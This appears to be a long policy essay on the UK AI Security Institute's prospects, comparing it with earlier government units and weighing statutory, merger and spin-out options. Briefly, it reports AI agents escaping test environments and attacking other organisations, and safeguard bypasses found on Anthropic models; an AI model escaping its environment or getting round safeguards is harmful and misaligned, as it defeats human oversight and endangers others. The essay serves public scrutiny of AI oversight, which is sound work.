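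The letter was about "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human involvement. De Zoete and Burnikell wrote that companies were already using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported that full self-improvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". De Zoete and Burnikell believed that AI's capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, but said they "remain highly uncertain".

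Self (2026), in *Burnham*, quotes two further points that make the warning more urgent. The institute's leaders saw "no reliable evidence" that existing safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. They also thought that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration "may only become available once it is already under way". If they are right, a government that waits for proof will act too late. But this also makes the warning hard to test, because a lack of clear evidence is consistent with both a real danger and a false alarm. The letter's writers were open about their uncertainty.

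Burnham read out the letter's main conclusion on 30 November to the Liaison Committee, the group of select committee chairs that questions the prime minister. He said the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point". He announced a new Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair himself, and said that AI safety would be at the top of the agenda when Britain took over the presidency of the G20 in 2027. He wanted the group to agree on a "Manchester Compact" with four principles:

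- People should stay in control of AI and be able to step in when it goes wrong.
- Developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks.
- AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The third principle describes roughly what the institute already does, on terms that companies can refuse.

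Few startup-style units have had this much influence on a prime minister's public position. Michael Barber told Tony Blair which targets were off track, and the Vaccine Taskforce briefed Boris Johnson every week, but both were reporting on programmes that the prime minister had already chosen. De Zoete and Burnikell helped persuade Burnham to take up the subject in the first place. Recent cyberattacks also helped. The Department for Work and Pensions had just suffered one that Burnham believed AI had made possible, and he told the committee that there had been more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

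The timing also raises a question about the institute's independence. Burnham spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on a Saturday, the institute dated its letter on the Sunday, and he used it in front of MPs on the Monday. He and the institute very probably planned this together. That doesn't make the warning less sincere or the analysis wrong, but the public saw the letter because it suited the prime minister. A letter that criticised his policy or described Britain's access to new models as inadequate might not have been released, and the institute's legal form would give it no right to publish one.

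Burnham also gave the institute more work. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), it was to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Only about seven weeks earlier, a minister had had to lobby for permission to test an American model. Burnham also offered the institute's expertise to other countries and its independent evaluations to AI companies. GDS took on a similar range of duties in 2016 with a much larger budget, but it had already lost the minister who could make departments cooperate, while the institute still had an interested prime minister.

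## What the units have in common and where the institute differs

At the start of December 2026, the AI Security Institute was about three years and seven months old, counting from the announcement of the taskforce that became it. The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT) was the same age when it left government. The Government Digital Service (GDS) still had its minister, founders and spending controls at roughly that age. The table gives the main dates for the six units, with each unit's approximate age in brackets.

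| Unit | Founded | Sponsor | Source of authority | First loss of sponsor | First change of host | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDS | 2011 | Francis Maude | Spending controls | 2015 (4 years) | July 2024, Cabinet Office to DSIT (13 years) | Enlarged, in the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport |
| BIT | July 2010 | David Cameron and Oliver Letwin | Trial results and access to senior officials | None while in government | February 2014, Cabinet Office to a part-owned company (3 years 7 months) | Company owned by Nesta |
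| Vaccine Taskforce | Spring 2020 | Boris Johnson | Money and fast approval by ministers | September 2022 (2 years 4 months) | August 2021, BEIS to joint control with the health department (15 months) | Closed since October 2022 |
| Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation | November 2018 | Theresa May's ministers | Advice only | July 2019 (8 months) | February 2023, culture department to DSIT (4 years 3 months) | Broken up in January 2025 |
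| Incubator for AI (i.AI) | Late 2023 | Oliver Dowden | Tools that departments could choose to use | July 2024 (8 months) | July 2024, Cabinet Office to DSIT (8 months) | Team inside GDS since January 2025 |
| AI Security Institute | April 2023 | Rishi Sunak | Expertise and agreements with AI companies | July 2024 (14 months) | July 2026, DSIT to Cabinet Office (3 years 3 months) | Separate unit in the Cabinet Office |

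The intervals vary too much to give a typical lifespan. GDS lost its minister and director after about four years but stayed in the Cabinet Office for another nine. i.AI merged into GDS about 14 months after launching. The ethics centre lasted six years and two months, although in less than three years ministers had dropped the plan to make it independent.

Five explanations for decline recur in these histories, though none fits every case: the sponsor leaves, the founders leave, growth blurs the mission, the unit's skills spread until it is no longer distinctive, or a reorganisation takes away its separate standing.

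### When the sponsor leaves

GDS is the clearest example, because departments could resist it much more easily after Maude left. i.AI fits too, since it had to move within days of Dowden losing office. The ethics centre fits more loosely. May's ministers promised to legislate for it but left office eight months after setting it up, and their successors never introduced a bill.

But BIT left government while Cameron and Maude were both still in office, and Maude arranged the deal. Ministers also announced the Vaccine Taskforce's merger in June 2022, when Johnson, who had appointed its first chair, was still prime minister. Once a unit has done what its sponsor wanted, the sponsor may be as willing to let it go as a successor who never supported it.

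Two prime ministers have left office since the institute was founded, Sunak in 2024 and Keir Starmer in 2026, and each successor kept it. Andy Burnham has also used its warnings as a basis for his own policy. The extra £120 million that the Treasury promised it in October does not guarantee its future, because GDS won £455 million in the same year that Maude left and still lost its authority over the next few years.

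Ministers who sponsor these units can also leave office quickly. Darren Jones announced his new taskforces in January 2026. By September he was a former minister, AJ Bell reported, and was writing to Burnham and the heads of the UN and the OECD to ask for a treaty on superintelligence.

### When the founders leave

This is hard to separate from the loss of a sponsor, because both happened at GDS in 2015. The Vaccine Taskforce is a better test. Kate Bingham left after about seven months, and the taskforce kept securing and supplying vaccines for nearly two more years. She had signed the most important contracts by then, so her departure did less harm than it would have at a unit whose work had no natural end. David Halpern, by contrast, ran BIT for 13 years, and it prospered for most of that time. i.AI has lost its founding director but still releases new tools.

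The institute's founding director, chief scientist and chief technology officer no longer lead it full-time. GDS's founders left for a consultancy, where they could criticise the government but not protect their old unit. By contrast, the institute's first director, Ollie Ilott, now leads Burnham's AI Taskforce, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). Jade Leung advises the same taskforce on security. Its chair is Patrick Vallance, who had pushed for the Vaccine Taskforce in 2020. The government's announcement of his appointment, *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026), credits him with leading the Vaccine Taskforce, though Bingham chaired it.

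The institute has friends close to the prime minister, which GDS did not have after 2015. Like the ethics centre in 2023, it also has a neighbour that works on a related subject and might want some of the same people. I expect Ilott and Leung to help the institute more than they harm it.

### Growth and the spread of skills

Only GDS clearly lost focus because it grew. BIT grew mostly after it left government, and for a company a wider range of work meant more customers. The ethics centre stayed small, but ministers changed its mission a great deal. The Vaccine Taskforce grew quickly but stayed focused on buying vaccines, and its longer-term work suffered as a result.

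One case in five is weak support for a general rule, but the institute shows more signs of this problem than of the others. Since 2025 ministers have given it work on criminal misuse, a larger part in Britain's diplomacy and now work on technical standards. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October 2026, followed Burnham's promise at the UN three weeks earlier to work towards principles and standards for the most capable systems. The institute said it would help developers agree on good practice that might later become formal standards.

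Writing standards is much closer to the institute's existing work than running an academy was to GDS's work building websites, since people who test models ought to know what good practice looks like. But the researchers who can write a credible standard are probably also the ones who design the hardest tests. If drafting documents for the G20 keeps staff from testing major new models, the comparison with GDS will be fair.

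A unit can also become less distinctive because it succeeds. Kattel and Takala give this explanation for GDS, and it partly fits BIT, since other departments had set up their own behavioural teams by the time the government sold its share. i.AI's competition came from software companies, which turned one of its ideas into a standard product. By contrast, Bingham complained that the Vaccine Taskforce's skills had not become established anywhere.

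The institute gives away its testing software, Inspect, which other governments and AI companies already use, so its methods could become commonplace over time. That would threaten the institute less than it did GDS or i.AI, because people who distrust a company won't be satisfied by its tests of its own model, and some of the institute's work depends on secret knowledge about weapons that outsiders can't copy.

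### Reorganisation

Three of the five earlier units lost their separate standing when the government merged or divided them, and all three had already moved to a new host. i.AI merged into GDS six months after moving to DSIT. The Vaccine Taskforce closed 14 months after two departments took joint control of it, and the government broke up the ethics centre 23 months after it joined DSIT.

The institute moved to the Cabinet Office in July 2026. If the same intervals held, it would stop being a separate body between January 2027 and June 2028. I wouldn't treat this as a forecast, because it rests on three cases, two of which ended in the same merger. A move may also be a symptom of a unit's weakness, in which case it predicts trouble but doesn't cause it. GDS moved on the same day as i.AI and came out larger, because it absorbed the others.

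The institute also kept its leader, budget and name when it moved, and the Cabinet Office has no bigger testing body for it to join. The move is a warning sign only if it leads ministers to ask why they need both the institute and the AI Taskforce.

### Two changes of prime minister

Small units can survive a change of prime minister because the new one has more urgent things to do than close them. The ethics centre lasted through four changes, from May to Johnson, Liz Truss, Sunak and Starmer, before the government broke it up. GDS outlasted Cameron and May before its split in 2021. Supporters of the institute can point out that it has kept its separate identity under three prime ministers from two parties, but given these earlier cases, that is less unusual than it sounds.

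The institute has done more than survive, though. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) reported that Burnham scrapped what remained of Starmer's digital identity scheme in the same week that he moved the institute closer to him. He was plainly willing to drop his predecessor's technology projects, so his choice to keep this one is better evidence of support than survival alone. However, he had been prime minister for only about four months by the end of November.

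### Rising demand and national security

Most of the other units became less necessary, or at least seemed to. By autumn 2022 the NHS had plenty of Covid vaccines, and by 2025 officials could use a commercial chatbot in place of Redbox. But the institute's subject keeps growing. Its October paper argued that AI progress had outpaced several practices developers use to manage risk, and its leaders told Burnham in November that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times.

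However, more demand for the work does not guarantee that the government will want the unit to do it. Government computer systems kept ageing while GDS lost its authority, and the Vaccine Taskforce ended despite the risk of another pandemic. Ministers can respond to a growing problem by creating a new body, as they did in October with the biosecurity lab. A growing problem also leads to calls for a regulator with legal powers, which the institute has never wanted to be. In the October paper it repeated that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers.

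The institute's national security role gives it lasting allies that no earlier unit had to the same extent, and ministers are reluctant to cut anything they have said keeps the public safe. But a security role doesn't guarantee a unit a place near the prime minister. The reorganisation that moved the institute into the Cabinet Office also moved the Investment Security Unit, which screens business deals for security risks, from there to the business department. The government wanted a smaller centre of government, and security work can continue in another department under another name.

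### Consent from companies and from Washington

The institute depends on AI companies, which sets it apart even from the earlier units that had no powers. The BIT trials used letters that government departments were already sending, and the centre could write its reports without anyone's permission. The institute could keep its minister, staff and budget and still have nothing new to test if companies withheld their new models.

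In June 2026 a minister in the House of Lords listed the institute among "only a handful of organisations" that had seen two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, before their release. The institute lost access three months later. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) described this as Anthropic declining to submit its model, and the White House's role became public only later that month. In October, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported, citing the Telegraph, that the Trump administration had dropped its request to the companies.

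The institute therefore needs two kinds of consent, one of them from a foreign government that can withdraw it without consulting Parliament or the companies. It will probably need more consent over time. Its October paper noted that risks now appear earlier, while companies are still developing their models. Testers who see only the finished model will miss those risks, so the institute will have to ask for access to work that companies guard even more closely than a model awaiting release.

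Some of the new British bodies will have the same weakness. According to HM Treasury, OpenAI and Anthropic will give the biosecurity lab up to £200 million in credits for using their models. That is twice what the government initially gave the institute's forerunner.

### What research on public bodies shows

Political scientists have used survival models to study how long British public bodies last. These models estimate the risk that a body that exists at the start of a year will end during that year, and how much its features or political surroundings raise or lower that risk. Unlike a simple average of lifespans, they can properly include bodies that still existed when the data ended.

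James, Petrovsky and colleagues (2015), in *The Politics of Agency Death*, applied this method to Britain's executive agencies between 1989 and 2012. They found that "politics trumps performance". Ministers tended to close agencies that earlier ministers had created, to make their own mark, and heavy media attention made this more likely. Agencies that missed their targets were no more likely to be closed than others, and replacements performed no better than the agencies they replaced. Agencies that relied less on money voted by Parliament had some protection.

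If those results apply to the institute, the quality of its research will do little to save it, and its fame could even put it at risk when the next minister arrives. Its renaming in 2025 and its move in 2026 may have been easy ways for new ministers to show they had changed something without closing anything. The institute also lacks the financial protection of outside income, since almost all its money comes from government. BIT is the only one of the six units that built up a large outside income.

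The results transfer only partly, because executive agencies are a different kind of body. Civil Service World's *One step forward, two steps back* explains that a 1988 government report, Next Steps, proposed that agencies carry out the government's executive work within a framework set by a department, with as much independence as possible for their managers. Typical agencies, such as the Driver and Vehicle Licensing Agency, are large, do routine work and have targets against which anyone can compare their results. A unit inside a department usually has no such targets, and a minister can end it so quietly that a researcher compiling a list might miss it.

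A second study, *Credibility and Agency Termination Under Parliamentarism* (Greasley and Hanretty, 2016), followed 723 arm's-length bodies from 1985 to 2008, of which 420 came to an end. It leaves out executive agencies, which are closer to ministers than the bodies it covers. The study sorted the bodies by whether their main purpose was regulation, fair decision-making, expertise or representing interest groups. The table shows how some features changed the yearly risk of closure.

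| Feature | Effect on the yearly risk |
|---|---|
| Regulator, compared with a representative body | 50% lower |
| Expert body, compared with a representative body | 24% lower, but the evidence is weak |
| Executive body or non-ministerial department, compared with an advisory body | 46% lower |
| Government clearly to the right of average, with average public debt | 19% higher |
| Government far from the politics of the one that created the body | No detectable effect |

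Greasley and Hanretty think governments spare regulators because closing one would weaken investors' trust that the rules won't suddenly change. The Food Standards Agency, for example, survived talk of abolition in 2010 but lost its work on food labelling and authenticity. When horse meat later turned up in ready meals, the National Audit Office and the chair of a Commons committee both linked the scandal to those changes.

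The institute is among the less protected bodies in these comparisons, because it offers expertise and cannot regulate. *Agency termination in the UK*, a study of the coalition government's mass closure of public bodies in 2010, found that advisory bodies were five times more likely to be listed for closure. An expert body can also lose its reason to exist. The government dissolved the Apple and Pear Research Council in 2003 after a critical review and years of decline in the industry it served. The AI industry is not in a similar decline.

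In the two larger studies, James and colleagues found that new ministers close their predecessors' agencies, while Greasley and Hanretty found that it made no difference whether the new government was ideologically close to the old one. These findings are compatible if ministers care more about getting credit than about ideology. *Agency Problems and the Politics of Administrative Reorganization*, which traces every Swedish executive agency from 1960 to 2014, argues that governments also often reorganise agencies to undo the protection that earlier governments gave them. If so, a statute would slow a hostile minister down but might also give him a reason to act.

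Greasley and Hanretty also found that high public debt raised the risk mainly for bodies in their third to seventh years, and more under left-wing governments. The institute is in its fourth year, and Labour is in government. But public debt in their data never rose above 52.5% of GDP, far below its present level, so I wouldn't rely on this finding here. Their model is also only moderately good at prediction. Given two bodies, it correctly identifies the one that will last longer about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

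### The closure of 18F

The American digital team 18F is a useful comparison because it was the same kind of unit under a different constitution. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles buildings and purchasing for the federal government, set it up in 2014. The team hired technologists for limited terms to build and repair online services, and other agencies paid for its work. The GSA closed it overnight on 1 March 2025, less than six weeks after Donald Trump returned to the White House. Elon Musk, who was leading Trump's cost-cutting drive, had publicly attacked the team a few weeks earlier.

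By then 18F was almost 11 years old and had survived two changes of president and Trump's first term. The institute has survived two changes of prime minister. Having paying customers did not save 18F either, which is at odds with the finding that financial autonomy gives British agencies some protection. Trump kept its sister team, the United States Digital Service, but renamed it and put it to work for Musk's project. A government can keep a unit's staff and budget but completely change their purpose, which a count of closures would miss.

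The comparison has limits. American studies have generally found that public bodies are at more risk when their political opponents take power, but Greasley and Hanretty found no such effect in Britain. Musk also had unusual freedom to cut. 18F's closure does show that a unit without its own law can go from apparently secure to closed in weeks, with no visible decline beforehand.

### Six famous cases

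The six units in the table are there because people wrote about them, and journalists, auditors and academics tend to write about units with powerful sponsors, large budgets or public quarrels. A team that quietly did its job for ten years would not be in the table, nor would one that closed after six months and left no public record. There is no way to tell which kind is more common, so the table could make startup-style units look either more or less successful than they are.

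There is also no comparison group of ordinary units. British governments often reorganise their teams and departments, so it may be wrong to blame the startup model for what happens to most small teams. DSIT, the department that created the institute, lasted less than three and a half years, and the institute has outlived it. The Greasley and Hanretty data allow a rough comparison. About 7% of the bodies they studied ended each year, and at that rate just under a third would end within five years. Three of the institute's five predecessors closed, merged or left government within five years. If each had faced only the ordinary risk, there would still be nearly a one in five chance that three or more would have ended that way. The five cases are also not fully independent, since a single decision in January 2025 changed three of them.

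People also disagree about what counts as decline. Greasley and Hanretty treat mergers, splits and departures from the public sector as terminations. By that definition, BIT ended in 2014, just before its fastest growth, and none of the institute's five predecessors has lasted. Panchamia and Thomas ask instead whether useful changes outlived the team, and by their test GDS and BIT are both successes. Greasley and Hanretty also include renaming among the changes that can wipe out a body's reputation, so a strict scorer could count the institute's February 2025 renaming against it, even though it kept largely the same people and work.

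## Four possible futures for the institute

The institute could stay a flexible unit near the prime minister, get its own Act of Parliament, merge into a larger body or lose its work to organisations outside government. These futures can overlap. An Act could keep the institute inside the Cabinet Office, for example, and its researchers could move to a non-profit whatever its legal form.

### Staying at the centre

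The institute's admirers in government think it works because it has expertise, quick access to ministers and no power to punish anyone. A company can show it an unreleased model without starting a legal process, and the institute's directors can write to the prime minister on a Sunday and see him act on the Monday. At the Liaison Committee on 30 November, Burnham credited Rishi Sunak with founding it and called it a "global asset", according to the transcript Byrne (2026) published in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

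Kanishka Narayan made a broader case for expert institutions in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), a speech on 12 October. He recalled that Parliament had passed laws to protect children in the mills, but they achieved little because the state couldn't enforce them. In 1833 Parliament created a factory inspectorate, which began with just four people for thousands of mills. Narayan concluded that governments need expertise as well as laws, and he praised the institute's "over a hundred exceptional technical experts". But his example is a better argument for a statutory body, because the Factory Act of 1833 let the inspectors enter mills and punish owners who broke the rules, whereas the institute's experts see only what companies agree to show them.

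The closest precedent is Tony Blair's Delivery Unit, which also worked for the prime minister and had no formal power over the organisations it examined. (GDS is less similar, because it could block departments' spending.) The Delivery Unit weakened once Blair had less time for it.

Burnham's interest may not last either, since it is so recent. *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that he had previously said he needed persuading to have a cabinet minister for AI. Supporters can answer that he has since committed himself to the subject. He will chair the new Cabinet committee, and Britain's G20 presidency will give him deadlines throughout 2027. A committee also obliges other ministers to attend, much as Blair's stocktakes did.

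This is a fair answer for the next year or so. After that the presidency ends, and a prime minister can stop chairing a committee without announcing it. His attention also can't guarantee access to American models. On 25 September, when Narayan already had his seat at the Cabinet table, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month.

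Some of the signs will appear soon. If the institute publishes its new standards before the G20 meeting in Miami and still tests the next few major models on time, it can probably do both jobs. It would also be a good sign if it replaced Geoffrey Irving and Jade Leung with scientists of similar standing, and if the 2027 spending review gave it several years of funding under its own name. It would be a bad sign if Burnham were sending a deputy to chair the committee by the summer.

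### A body with its own Act

Supporters of a statute think the institute's work matters too much to depend on the goodwill of ministers and companies. On 7 September 2026 researchers and lawmakers met in Parliament to discuss superintelligent AI. *UK needs regulation to tackle superintelligent AI, researchers, lawmakers say* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the speakers called for a statutory footing for the institute, licences for advanced AI and safeguards in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Because this was a conference and not a debate, ministers did not have to reply.

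A week later a committee of MPs and peers made a different proposal. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) argues that many regulators deal with some of the harms from AI but none coordinates the overall response. The committee was mostly concerned with discrimination, privacy and redress. It wanted a new oversight body "with teeth" to regulate the entire AI supply chain, as Woollacott (2026) reported in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. Campaigning for AI regulation does not always help the institute, because such a body could either have the institute do its testing or hire its own testers and compete with it.

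The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, chaired by Liam Byrne, made the most detailed proposals in November in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The MPs called the institute's work "invaluable" but stressed that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. They listed ten gaps in Britain's rules, including the lack of any legal right of access to models and of any power to restrict or halt their use.

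In a Lords debate in June, a peer had gone further and asked for the institute itself to be able to delay or prevent a launch. The peer said the institute had found ways round the safeguards on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5 before their launch, including some that could let someone extract instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the models anyway. This example doesn't settle the case for such a power, because the institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, and a rule against releasing any model with such a gap would have stopped them all. A power to block releases needs a threshold, and the first gap on the committee's list is that Britain hasn't defined one.

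### What ministers have answered

Labour promised the institute a statutory footing in 2024 and repeated the promise in January 2025. That July an MP asked whether the technology secretary planned to give it statutory powers. In her answer, published by UK Parliament, the minister Feryal Clark did not mention the institute. She wrote that expert regulators should regulate most AI systems "at the point of use", meaning in the field where the AI is used, such as medicine or lending.

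In October 2025 a member of the Lords asked whether the institute would get "binding regulatory functions". Baroness Lloyd of Effra replied by describing the institute's research, repeating the point about existing regulators, and saying that the most advanced systems posed "distinct opportunities and risks". Neither minister rejected the idea or repeated the promise.

Regulation at the point of use makes sense for a tool that sorts job applications, because a regulator can question the employer who uses it. It doesn't help much with a model that could teach a stranger to make a pathogen, since no regulator oversees that stranger's field. Ministers have filled some gaps product by product. According to Westminster Brief, an MP said in May 2026 that relying on voluntary commitments was not enough, and the minister pointed to new powers over unregulated chatbots in the Crime and Policing Act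 2026.

The tone changed in August, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their test environments and attacked other organisations. Narayan told Reuters that if regulation looked like a way to force testing before release, "of course, we will look at it". He also warned against "obsessing only with the mechanism", according to IT Pro's *Reports*. In a letter to Byrne on 23 September, Narayan (2026) wrote that the government was considering "the full range of potential interventions", and in his October speech he promised to legislate "wherever necessary".

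These statements leave the government free to do nothing. In October, Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover. On 1 December, the day after Burnham announced his four principles, Khan noted that Burnham still hadn't committed to new laws.

### What an Act would protect

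The obvious precedent is the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk science. Under the Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022, ministers can dissolve it by regulations, which don't require a new Act, but not until February 2032, ten years after the 2022 Act passed. Closing ARIA sooner would require another Act of Parliament. An institute with the same clause could plan its research across at least two general elections.

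The clause protects ARIA from closure but does little else. Ministers still set its budget, so they could keep it open with almost nothing to spend. They also appoint its chair, and the clause does not address conflicts of interest in that role. In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, complained that ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, intended to stay on while taking a global lobbying job at Anthropic. In her letter to Narayan, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she called this "a clear conflict of interest" and asked what would prevent Clifford from sharing commercially valuable information.

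People who ask for a "statutory footing" often don't distinguish between separate legal existence, independence from ministers and the power to make companies submit to testing. British bodies combine these in different ways.

| Body | Separate legal existence | Independence from ministers | Power over companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARIA | Yes | Chooses its own projects, but ministers set its budget and appoint its chair | None |
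| Ofcom, the communications regulator | Yes | Decides its own cases, but ministers appoint its chair | Can demand information and impose fines |
| Investment Security Unit | No, it is a team in a department | None, because ministers take the decisions | Ministers can demand information and block deals |
| AI Security Institute | No, it is a team in a department | None in law | None |

The Investment Security Unit is the most useful comparison. Parliament gave ministers the power to block takeovers that threaten national security, and the unit examines the deals for them. The institute could get compulsory access to models in the same way without becoming a separate body. The committee's MPs seem to favour something similar, since they want decisions about acceptable risk to rest with a government that answers to Parliament. An Act copied from ARIA's would instead protect the institute from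 ministers, and AI companies could still refuse it access to their models.

An Act would need separate clauses to make the institute independent, such as a right to publish findings and a duty to report to Parliament. Without them, even an institute with ARIA's protection might have had to wait for Burnham's consent before publishing its November letter. The ethics centre got neither its Act nor a duty to report to Parliament.

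### The objection to compulsion

The institute could lose more access than it gained if testing became compulsory. Most developers of the leading models are American or Chinese, and the committee's MPs accepted that they are outside Britain's jurisdiction. Parliament could still require a test before anyone sells a model in Britain, as it requires approval for medicines. A company might then release its models late in Britain, or do only what the law required and stop offering the informal help that makes a test useful. The danger described in the institute's letter, AI that builds better AI, would probably appear first in a model that a company uses only on its own computers in California, where British law would have the least effect.

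The law would also be difficult to write. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), describes continuing disagreement about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. Researchers can work productively despite this disagreement, but an Act has to define which models and dangers it covers.

Supporters of compulsion reply that voluntary access has already failed once, in September. They can also point out that parts of the European Union's AI Act now require testing, and that some companies say they want rules. In early December Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published five principles for AI safety legislation, including a speed limit on AI that improves itself. His general support for legislation makes it harder for Anthropic to object to a British test on principle, though it does not commit the company to accepting one.

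On balance, the case for a legal right of access is stronger than the case for a separate legal body. The institute lost access in September, but nobody in government has threatened to close it.

The first sign will be the government's reply to the committee, due by convention within two months, by mid-January 2027. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill could provide another, because it is already going through Parliament and the government plans to amend it for other reasons. A bill that named the institute would mean far more than another ministerial promise. It could easily include only one of a delay on dissolution like ARIA's, a right to publish and a right of access, so it would be worth checking for all three. If ministers instead create an AI regulator and leave the institute out of the bill, its staff would have reason to worry.

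### Absorption by the security agencies

The case for moving the institute into the security agencies would rest on its work on weapons and cyberattacks, which depends on secret knowledge. Narayan told Parliament in March 2026 that the institute works with the national security community. After the move, one organisation could find out that a new model was good at breaking into a particular kind of network and warn the people who run such networks, without passing secrets between departments.

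The closest precedent is CERT-UK, a small Cabinet Office team that began coordinating the national response to cyberattacks in 2014. In October 2016 the government merged it into the new National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ. The name disappeared, but the work continued in a larger organisation with more technical staff. The centre publishes a lot of advice and warnings, so a unit inside an intelligence agency can still speak to the public.

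The main objection to making the institute part of GCHQ is that it would find it harder to recruit. GCHQ employs only British citizens and vets them at length, while the institute accepts almost all nationalities and attracts academics by letting them publish. AI companies might also hesitate to give an unreleased model to an agency whose job includes breaking into other people's systems.

A supporter could reply that companies already know GCHQ is involved, since its director sat on the taskforce's advisory board in 2023 and its former chief AI officer ran the institute for most of a year. That answers the companies' worry better than the recruits', because a foreign researcher who cannot join GCHQ would still have to leave. The government could avoid this by moving only the teams that work on cyberattacks and weapons, but it would then split the institute much as it split the ethics centre.

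Job adverts would give an early warning, especially if they began to require British citizenship or the highest level of security clearance. A fall in the number of research papers would be another early sign. The National Cyber Action Plan, which the Prime Minister's Office has promised for 9 December, may also show which body the government trusts to judge how well AI can hack.

### Absorption by the AI Taskforce

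Merging the institute into the AI Taskforce (2026) would be easier, because both are already in the same part of government. Ministers would have one team to ask about AI, and the institute would not have to negotiate with the taskforce over who does what. Ollie Ilott, who runs the taskforce, and Leung, who advises it, both helped to build the institute and would presumably look after it. The precedent is the enlarged GDS of 2025, whose creators also promised a single centre. That merger kept i.AI's public identity but ended the ethics unit.

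However, a merged institute would be testing AI for people whose job is to get it used. Ministers already describe its work as partly serving that goal. In his March answer, Narayan said the institute's purpose was to understand the risks of advanced AI, but added that it worked with security experts to ensure that AI "delivers on its potential for UK growth".

The committee's MPs give the best reply, though they were not discussing a merger. They argue that AI won't spread through the economy unless people trust it, so a team that wants people to use AI has good reason to want honest tests. That is probably right over ten years, but it is less reassuring when a bad result would embarrass a minister who has just announced a contract with the company whose AI was tested.

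The government might not announce such a merger, given how quietly it ended the ethics centre. The evidence would be in routine documents. The institute's director might start reporting to the head of the taskforce, or the Cabinet Office's accounts might stop giving the institute a separate budget. If the post of chief technology officer stayed empty while the taskforce hired scientists, that would also suggest a merger.

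### Work that leaves the state

In a formal spin-out, the institute would become a company or charity. It could then set its own pay and would no longer have to move each time a prime minister reorganised departments. It might also find customers. MPs on the committee think Britain could become a world leader in exporting AI assurance.

A formal spin-out is unlikely unless governments agree to pay for it jointly. The Behavioural Insights Team is the obvious precedent, but it had many potential clients and did not need official authority or secrets. The institute's most natural customers would be the AI companies. Depending on them would be worse than depending on the government, because they could stop paying the institute to test their models after a bad result.

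The work is more likely to leave with the staff. Irving is setting up a non-profit to research alignment, and others may follow, as GDS's founders did when they went to Public Digital. People who leave can now join or start organisations with more access to the AI companies than the institute has.

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access much like that of its own employees. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, was a partner of the British taskforce in 2023 under its old name, ARC Evals. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

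In mid-November OpenAI followed with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

METR's first results show why such access is useful. Its staff examined internal data to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They also estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI accounted for most of the acceleration. This is close to the subject of the institute's letter to Burnham, and testers probably could not have measured it by questioning a finished model.

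### How independent the outsiders are

Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners who work inside banks. The comparison makes the arrangement sound stronger than it is, because METR's staff are there by invitation, while bank examiners work for a regulator with legal powers.

This soon affected Parliament. On 27 November, Byrne asked Anthropic for the full version of METR's report. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused on 4 December in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), saying that the redacted passages were commercially sensitive and could help other developers to move faster. White conceded that the redactions made it "hard for others to verify METR's work".

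Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for the full report in confidence by 11 December. He wrote that White's reasoning added to concerns that AI companies were putting competition before public safety. White has a point about publication, since details that speed up AI research could worsen the problem the report describes. That risk is a weaker reason to refuse a committee that offers to keep the report private.

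Defenders of the outside evaluators can fairly reply that the institute is no more open. Ministers won't say which companies have given it their latest models, and Byrne's committee had trouble arranging a meeting with it. METR, by contrast, published a finding that Anthropic's management called serious. Readers can currently learn more about how fast AI research is speeding up from METR's redacted report than from most of what the institute has published about pre-release tests.

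### What only a state body can do

The institute's main advantage is that it can use classified information. An outside evaluator can ask a model about a dangerous virus but may not know which part of the answer an attacker wouldn't already know. The institute can ask people who do. Its testers keep secrets out of the prompts they send to companies, but they use this knowledge to choose questions and judge answers.

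The institute can also pass on what it learns. A government witness told Parliament in oral evidence that the institute often speaks to Ofcom so that the regulator can act on risks earlier. The government has also promised to share its research with allies. An evaluator who has signed a company's confidentiality agreement may need permission to do either.

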